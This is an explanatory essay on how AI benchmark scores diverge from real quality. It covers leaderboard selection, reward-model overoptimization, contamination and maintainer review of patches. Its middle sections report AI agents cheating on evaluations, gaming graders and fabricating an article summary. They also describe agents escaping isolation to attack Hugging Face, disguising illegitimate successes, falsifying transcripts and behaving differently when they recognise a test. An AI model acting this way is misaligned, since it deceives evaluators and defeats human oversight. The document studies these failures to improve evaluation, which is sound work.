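Very large errors almost never happen when errors follow a normal distribution, but they are more common in some other distributions. Suppose a company ranks programs by speed. Its timings are usually off by a few per cent, but occasionally a program crashes at the start and the clock records a thousandfold speed-up. If the company picks the top-ranked program out of ten, it will probably get a fast one, but if it picks from a million, it will get one that crashed.

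Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than they would be in a normal distribution. Suppose quality is still normal, but the chance of an error larger than *x* falls only in proportion to 1/*x*³. A candidate with a score of 10 almost certainly has ordinary quality and a huge error, since a quality of 10 would be about ten standard deviations above average. Higher quality still helps a little, because a better candidate can reach the same score with a slightly smaller error, which is slightly more common. A candidate of quality *q* is about 1 + 4*q*/*p* times as likely as an average candidate to get a high score *p*. Averaging over all candidates gives an expected quality of about 4/*p* at that score.

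| Proxy score | Expected quality, normal errors (*s*² = 1) | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.1 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold eventually brings the average quality of the selected group back to that of the whole population. If the tail of the errors is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, this average keeps rising with the threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors are normally distributed. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, it finds that higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers.

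A percentage score can't be wrong by more than 100 points, which gives ordinary benchmarks some protection against this problem. Measures without an upper limit, such as speed or profit, have less protection.

### Ten versions on one leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. The Arena converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one chatbot beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. A chatbot rated 15 points above another should win about 52% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

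Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model, each rating has a standard error of 10 points, and the company publishes only the highest. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published rating will be about 15 points too high on average. It would be about 6 points too high with two versions, 20 with twenty-seven and 25 with a hundred, so the first few extra versions raise the published rating the most.

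In practice the versions would differ in quality, so selection would favor better ones as well as luckier ones. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten will appear to be about 22 points above the average version, and by the selection formula half of that lead reflects a difference in true ratings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that several companies were testing many versions of their models privately and did not have to publish the results. In data from January to March 2025, they identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards. They also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models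 in between.

LMArena correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10, so two equally good models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because ordinary noise is enough for a company to benefit from publishing its best result.

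The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5. With the wider margins of error of the two Aya-Vision copies, testing 50 versions would add more than 20 points.

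LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as visitors cast new votes on the released model. This is true of any bias that comes from luck, which doesn't carry over to new votes. LMArena therefore planned that if more than ten models were tested in parallel before a release, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. New votes won't remove the bias if the company picked a version that pleases voters without being better, since the new voters will probably have similar tastes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of its critics work for Cohere, which competes on it.

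Versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions on a fixed benchmark, so testing another version adds less chance of a lucky high score than testing an unrelated model would. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related versions require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. Only the company knows the scores of its private versions, and the correlation also depends on how the leaderboard combines questions. For five versions of one small model, the correlation was 0.90 when the researchers pooled the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmarks' scores. One benchmark had 14,042 questions and the other 1,319, so most of the random variation in the average came from the smaller one, where the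 versions agreed less.

### Beyond the range where the proxy worked

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves candidates outside the range where people saw the proxy correlate with quality. For example, longer chatbot answers are often better because very short ones leave things out. A grader that learned this from ordinary answers may score a ten-page answer above a one-page one, even when the extra nine pages are padding.

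In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize too strongly against a learned grader. They studied *reward models*, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them as graders when training chatbots. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. The smaller models were the proxies, and the large model's score was treated as the true reward.

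The researchers then optimised a chatbot against each proxy in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they trained the chatbot to give answers that the proxy scored highly. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot wrote *n* answers and they kept the one the proxy scored highest. At first the true reward rose along with the proxy score, but as the proxy score kept rising, the true reward levelled off and then fell.

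They described the curve in terms of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chatbot's new answers and its original ones. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the chatbot comes to favour answers it would rarely have given before. The true reward *R* was close to

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

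*α* determines how quickly the reward rises at first, and *β* how quickly the gains shrink. With best-of-*n* sampling, the reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where it equals *α*²/(4*β*), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Halving *β* would therefore double both the highest possible gain and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they could be optimised further before the reward began to fall. The researchers found the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

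Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the fall, because in that model expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the scores were roughly normal. Some of their proofs also assume that a reward model's errors are independent of quality, which they warn is probably not true.

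Developers often penalize the chatbot during training for moving far from its original answers. In the 2022 experiment, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward at a given distance. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty could fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because a chatbot can greatly raise its average proxy score by giving a few extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often. This hardly changes the KL divergence, the measure of distance that the penalty uses.

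The experiment used GPT-3 models, but later work has found similar curves. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's verdicts to measure true quality, and those verdicts are themselves a proxy.

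Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but they had no simple formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of humans. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-*n* sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose linearly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. That growth is very slow, since √(log *M*) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as *M* goes from 600 to 300,000. A line in log *M* fitted almost as well, but lines in *M* or √*M* fitted much worse.

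Their theory uses the same mathematics as the case of the ten versions on the leaderboard, since the expected maximum of many normal draws also grows with the square root of a logarithm. It implies that developers should stop optimising earlier when the proxy is based on few comparisons than when it is based on many.

### Raising the score without raising the quality

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between a measure and quality. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them, which teaches the pupils nothing.

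The most familiar case in AI evaluation is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including pages that discuss benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve a share *q* of a benchmark's problems without help, and has memorised the answers to a random share *c* of them. It will score

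*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*

A model that can solve 60% of the problems and has memorised the answers to 20% will score 68%. The inflation is *c*(1 − *q*), where *c* is the share memorised and *q* is the share the model can solve, so weaker models gain more from the same amount of memorisation. With 20% memorised, a model that can solve half the problems gains 10 points, while one that can solve 90% gains only 2. Contamination can therefore make models look more alike than they are.

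Outsiders can rarely measure *c*, because companies seldom publish their training data. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs that leading models had seen the original fixes, but we can't tell from such signs how many points the models gained as a result. Singh and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a milder problem, training on material that resembles a test. They gave each version of a model the same amount of training but varied the share of data from Chatbot Arena. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions with answers judged by a language model. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The versions improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was probably specific to Arena-style questions.

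LMArena replied that the result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, since ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters. Singh and colleagues had noted that results on the two have a 98.6% correlation. But that correlation comes from the models people happened to compare, and it can break down when models are trained on Arena data. The experiment is therefore good evidence about ArenaHard scores but weaker evidence about Arena ratings.

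Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. The traditional example, which may be only a legend, is the reward that British officials in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In AI evaluation, the other party is often a developer who wants customers and knows they read leaderboards. It can also be the AI system itself, if it raises its score by its own actions. A developer can exploit any of the other three mechanisms on purpose. Publishing the best of 27 private versions exploits noise, and deliberately training on test questions would cause contamination. Correcting for ordinary noise won't be enough if the developer can decide how many versions to try.

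### Rankings can survive when scores do not

ImageNet, the photograph collection that won many researchers over to deep learning, remained useful for comparing models in the late 2010s, even though researchers had spent years choosing models by their accuracy on the same test photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set in much the same way as the original and reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on a harder version of the new test, but the ranking of the models largely held. On an easier version, the top eleven models lost between 0.5 and 0.8 points each, and none moved by more than one place. The pairs that swapped places had been within about 0.1 points of each other on the original test.

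Luck in selecting the top model could not have inflated its score much, because the original test was so large. The model's margin of error was about 0.15 points either way. Even the best of a thousand equally good models would have scored only about 0.3 points too high. On a test with 500 questions, picking the best of a thousand would inflate the score by almost 3 points, more than many of the gaps between leading models.

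The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes results like these as evidence that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. According to Sühr and colleagues' summary, he argues that rankings often carry over to other datasets and tasks even when scores do not. Sühr and colleagues agree, provided that all the models were trained on the same data. This condition holds for the ImageNet models in the main comparison but not for commercial language models.

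The contamination formula shows why this condition matters. If every model has memorised the same share of the answers, all the scores are too high, but a better model still scores higher. Suppose instead that one model can solve 60% of the problems and has memorised a fifth of the answers, while another can solve 65% and has memorised none. The weaker model scores 68% and the stronger one scores 65%.

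Rankings are also unreliable unless the gaps between models are large compared with the noise. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged results from six benchmarks. Only three of the leads passed an ordinary statistical test, even with no allowance for private selection. The typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error. A model near the top of such a leaderboard is very probably better than one near the bottom, but its lead over the next model down is usually too small to distinguish from noise.

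A laboratory that trains two models on the same data and compares them on a large new test is in much the same position as the ImageNet researchers. It can put some trust in the models' ranking even if it doubts their scores. A buyer comparing models from two companies has less reason to trust the ranking, because the companies may have trained on different data and tried different numbers of private versions.

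Reward models face much stronger pressure than ImageNet did. ImageNet researchers compared a limited number of designs, and each model learned from separate training photographs rather than from the test. When a chatbot trains against a reward model, every training step pushes it toward answers that the reward model scores more highly. Past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, even the ranking is wrong, because versions of the chatbot with higher proxy scores are worse.

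## What happens when the system under test responds to the measure?

In 1904, Berlin newspapers wrote about a horse called Hans, who answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed able to add, read, spell, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots. Hans also answered other people's questions, so the answers did not look like a trick between him and von Osten.

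In his book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether Hans could do any of this without help. In some trials, nobody who knew the answer was present. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame the failures on fatigue.

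| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Next, Pfungst used large blinders to find out how the answers reached the horse. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he certainly could not. In another 11 trials, he strained so hard to look round that nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner.

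Von Osten had preferred smaller blinders, which left far more trials in doubt. Hans certainly could not see the questioner in 25 of those 108 trials, and he got 24% of them right. In another 39, it was unclear whether he could see the questioner, and he got 72% right. Von Osten counted the unclear trials as ones in which Hans could not see, which raised his score without sight of the questioner to about 53%. That score would suggest that Hans didn't need to see the questioner to answer correctly.

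Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans began to tap when questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof. When Hans reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without meaning to, and he stopped. Pfungst could then get any answer he liked. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, Hans tapped 20.

The original test had therefore measured how well Hans reacted to tiny movements, and whether the questioner knew the answer. Noticing the movements took real skill, since most onlookers missed them even when they watched closely, but it wasn't arithmetic. Asking more questions of the same kind would only have made the case for arithmetic look stronger.

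### Shortcuts, reward hacking and recognised tests

Some AI systems learn shortcuts much as Hans did. Suppose a hospital trains a program to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The sickest patients can't leave their beds, so staff use a portable machine that prints a small label on each image. A program that looks for the label and ignores the lungs will score well on X-rays from that hospital. It does the same thing in the test and on the ward, and it needs no information about how anyone will grade it. Pfungst's method works well here because the evaluator can remove the label, or use X-rays on which the label is unrelated to the illness.

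In *reward hacking*, by contrast, the system raises its score without accomplishing the intended task, for example by obtaining answers that the evaluator meant to hide. It is a case of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law in which the system itself is the adversary. In 2026, researchers at Berkeley achieved near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

A system may also do a task by legitimate means but behave differently because it recognises the task as a test. It can do this without anything like a wish to deceive. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly. The readings were accurate for the car in the laboratory but were little guide to its emissions on the road.

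### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software work. Its main measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

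METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
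| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% time horizon would probably be below 16 hours by the first two rules and above it by the third, although the model did the same things in every case. With *s* honest successes, *f* failures and *c* cheating attempts, the three rates are

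*s*/(*s* + *f* + *c*), *s*/(*s* + *f*) and (*s* + *c*)/(*s* + *f* + *c*)

The gap between the lowest and the highest is the share of attempts that involved cheating.

Each rule depends on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed every time. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as in its other attempts at tasks of that length. For Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes assumes either that Sol could have solved all those tasks honestly or that the method doesn't matter. If METR missed some cheating, even 11.3 hours may be too high.

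The choice also affects Sol's rank. Transformer places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

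A company that wants working software can sensibly count cheating as failure, even if Sol could have done the work honestly, because a program that only satisfies the scorer is useless to the company. A security team may care more about what Sol can achieve by any means. But 270 hours would be a poor measure of that too, since a loophole in a week-long task may take only minutes to find.

*SpecBench* (2026) tests for reward hacking by comparing a coding agent's scores on two sets of tests, so evaluators don't have to decide which attempts were cheating. The agent gets a written specification and can see one set of tests, while the evaluator keeps the other hidden. The hidden tests check whether features work together as the specification requires. If an agent passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the benchmark records a reward-hacking gap of 25 points. The gap is a useful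 warning, but an agent that made an honest effort and overlooked some combinations of features would also have a gap.

### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models, including Sol, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. An agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

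METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys. The agents already had a way to produce flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. They therefore put much of their effort into making illegitimate successes look legitimate, though as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included that check.

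Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers had included weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the way the task required, apparently by mistake. This does not excuse the attack on another company, though a bad task can explain why an agent got stuck. Agents joined the attack even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

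Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked, always on a small scale. This is a problem for any evaluator who relies on transcripts to decide which attempts were honest. METR's conclusion about motives depends on similar evidence. Its team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only a few days on OpenAI's premises, and it left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

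### Can a model recognise a test?

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow explicit rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

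Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real use. If it recognises 80% of tests, an evaluator will observe a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If it mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, the rate in real use will be

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

The test would understate the problem by a factor of about three. If the model broke the rule equally often in tests and outside them, its ability to tell the two apart would not affect the result. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how well a model recognises tests and how much recognising one changes its behaviour.

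In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only how well models recognize tests. They gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

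These models were answering a direct question. They might not consider the same question during a task, or act on the answer. The recognition score also partly depends on which model wrote the real conversations. All the models Li and colleagues checked for this effect rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as especially realistic, so a researcher who drew most of the real conversations from that model would make every model look better at spotting tests.

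Counting how often models mention a test is not a reliable way to measure how often they recognise one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models and in their written answers. A simple statistical probe of each model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it recognised a test, and the prompts with the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely to produce such a sign. The probe may have partly picked up subject matter, because the test prompts differed from the ordinary conversations in more than their purpose.

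Recognising a test may not always have a large effect on a model. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but that this seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. In another case that Heidari and colleagues describe, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The direction of the error is also uncertain, since a model may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

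### Lack of ability, lack of compliance or a badly stated task?

Hans couldn't add, but he wasn't disobedient, since he did what von Osten had unknowingly rewarded. It is harder to say what a cheating AI system lacks. When Sol cheated on one of METR's tasks, the evaluator didn't get to see an honest attempt. The cheating isn't in itself evidence of inability, because Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly.

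Sometimes the fault is in the instructions. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to apply an airline's rule that passengers could not change basic economy flights. The rules did let passengers change cabin class and then change the flight, so the model used that route. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, this counted as a failure because the correct answer in the scoring guide was a refusal. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic made clear that the rule was meant to rule out changes by any route. The model's solution lowered its score, so it was not reward hacking, and many passengers would call it good service.

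If a system breaks a rule that the evaluator stated clearly, the problem is more likely to be compliance. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models eight kinds of task in which they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article. Nobody could have summarised it, but the model could have reported the gap, so the failure was not due to a lack of ability.

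Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or giving them a way to give up, made exploitation much less common but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that part of the problem was unclear instructions or the lack of an acceptable way to fail. The remaining cases are better evidence of poor compliance. Training also seems to contribute. In four pairs of models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the tasks 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that some earlier versions made too little progress on the harder tasks to exploit them, so part of the increase may come from greater ability.

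An evaluator can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the cheating stops when she states the rule clearly, the original wording was probably at fault. If it continues, she can close the loophole and run the task again. A system that now solves the task already had the ability. One that fails repeatedly probably lacks it, provided somebody has checked that the task is possible. A system that recognises the test may follow the clearer rule only during the test, so the evaluator also needs evidence from ordinary use.

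## How far do scores part from quality when qualified people check?

An evaluator can check a proxy by asking competent people to judge work that already has a score, or by waiting to see how the work turns out. If the result is worse than the score suggested, the score may be wrong, as when a patch passes its tests but doesn't fix the fault. The score may also accurately measure test performance but be a poor guide to use, because the conditions of use differ from those of the test. For example, a model that diagnoses well from a doctor's complete notes may do badly with a patient who leaves out half the symptoms. Better tests would catch the bad patch, but a harder medical exam that still supplied complete notes would not help the patient.

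### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026 METR published a detailed comparison of this kind for software. It recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, but it acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

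The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68%. On average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about small details. Still, a model whose patches were as good as the human ones would probably not score 100% with these reviewers.

METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic grader's scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass its tests. METR counted any AI patch that failed the tests as rejected.

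On average, the models scored 34.9 percentage points higher with the tests than with the maintainers, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. We can work out the approximate averages from these two gaps. If the maintainers accepted a share *m* of the patches, the adjustment raised that share by

*m*/0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points

so *m* is about 23%. The adjusted figure is then about 33%, and the average test score about 58%. METR's own summary is that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass, even after the adjustment.

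The adjustment assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones by mistake. If they instead accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and they accept 34% of a model's patches overall, the share *g* that is really good satisfies 0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*) = 0.34. This gives 41%, rather than the 50% that the adjustment gives. The baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%, so its size is rather uncertain, but there is a gap in either case.

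Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because they did not fix the fault or broke something else. These are clear failures of the proxy, since a good test suite should have caught them. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

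Some of the gap comes from the test conditions. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. The 47 human patches had also already been accepted into their projects. METR therefore does not claim that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions might solve many of the problems. Other conditions favoured the models. For instance, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply. A useful follow-up would be to give each model the maintainers' comments and count how many patches the maintainers accept on the second attempt.

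It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model, in order of release | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

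Each model did better on the tests than the one before it, but the figures in the maintainers' column rise and fall. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* discusses whether the maintainers' verdicts show any improvement at all. I don't think five models are enough to tell. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to estimate these horizons, and it trusts only the finding that the tests overstate them.

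The direct comparison of trends also provides weak evidence. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have mostly been tested against maintainers' standards indirectly, through benchmarks such as the one in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and specified what they would accept. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission gets zero if it fails any requirement the rubric marks as essential. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this is a vendor's claim about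 its own benchmark.

### What the tests got right

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), suggests that tests can be quite accurate about a narrower question than whether code is ready to use. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to use as it stood.

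Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so this says little about how many passing patches are acceptable. Even if half of them were, a reviewer would find four unacceptable ones in a row about one time in 16. The faults are more informative:

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
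| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers' judgments of whether the core of the task worked matched the test results for 14 of the 15 patches. The reviewers seem to have known which patches had passed, which may have increased the agreement. In other respects, the patches that passed were about as flawed as those that failed. The tests were therefore a good proxy for working code but close to useless as a proxy for documentation.

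Maintainers in the 2026 study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one problem. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it looked at problems that a strong model kept failing. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random either, so the true rate of wrongly rejected patches is uncertain.

These two studies do not show that acceptance rose from none to about half. The human patches in the 2025 study changed over 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the 2026 study. METR's staff also counted missing tests as a fault, and all four passing patches had that fault, whereas maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore missing tests.

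A rejected patch may still be useful. METR estimated that someone would need 26 minutes on average to bring a patch that passed the tests up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough, but if they are close to right, the model's usefulness lies somewhere between what the number of acceptable patches suggests and what the number of passed tests suggests.

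### After the patch goes in

People who accept a patch are partly predicting how it will turn out, and several studies have checked the results. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written patches meant to improve a program's performance, such as its speed. Of 30 patches that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the patch had improved anything.

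Larger studies have followed accepted patches to see whether faults appear later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 accepted patches by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human patches in the same projects. If 5% of human patches needed a fix, for example, about 8% of the agents' patches would. When accepted, the patches that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others, so a more careful maintainer might not have caught many more of them.

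These comparisons are observational, and people may give agents different work from the work they do themselves, or watch the results more closely. AI-written code also varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed accepted changes for 90 days and compared patches by five commercial agents and by people. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that conclusions about how long agent-written code lasts can depend on how researchers measure its survival.

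### Medical knowledge that patients could not use

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised trial in which the main problem was a change in conditions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they were ill. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered.

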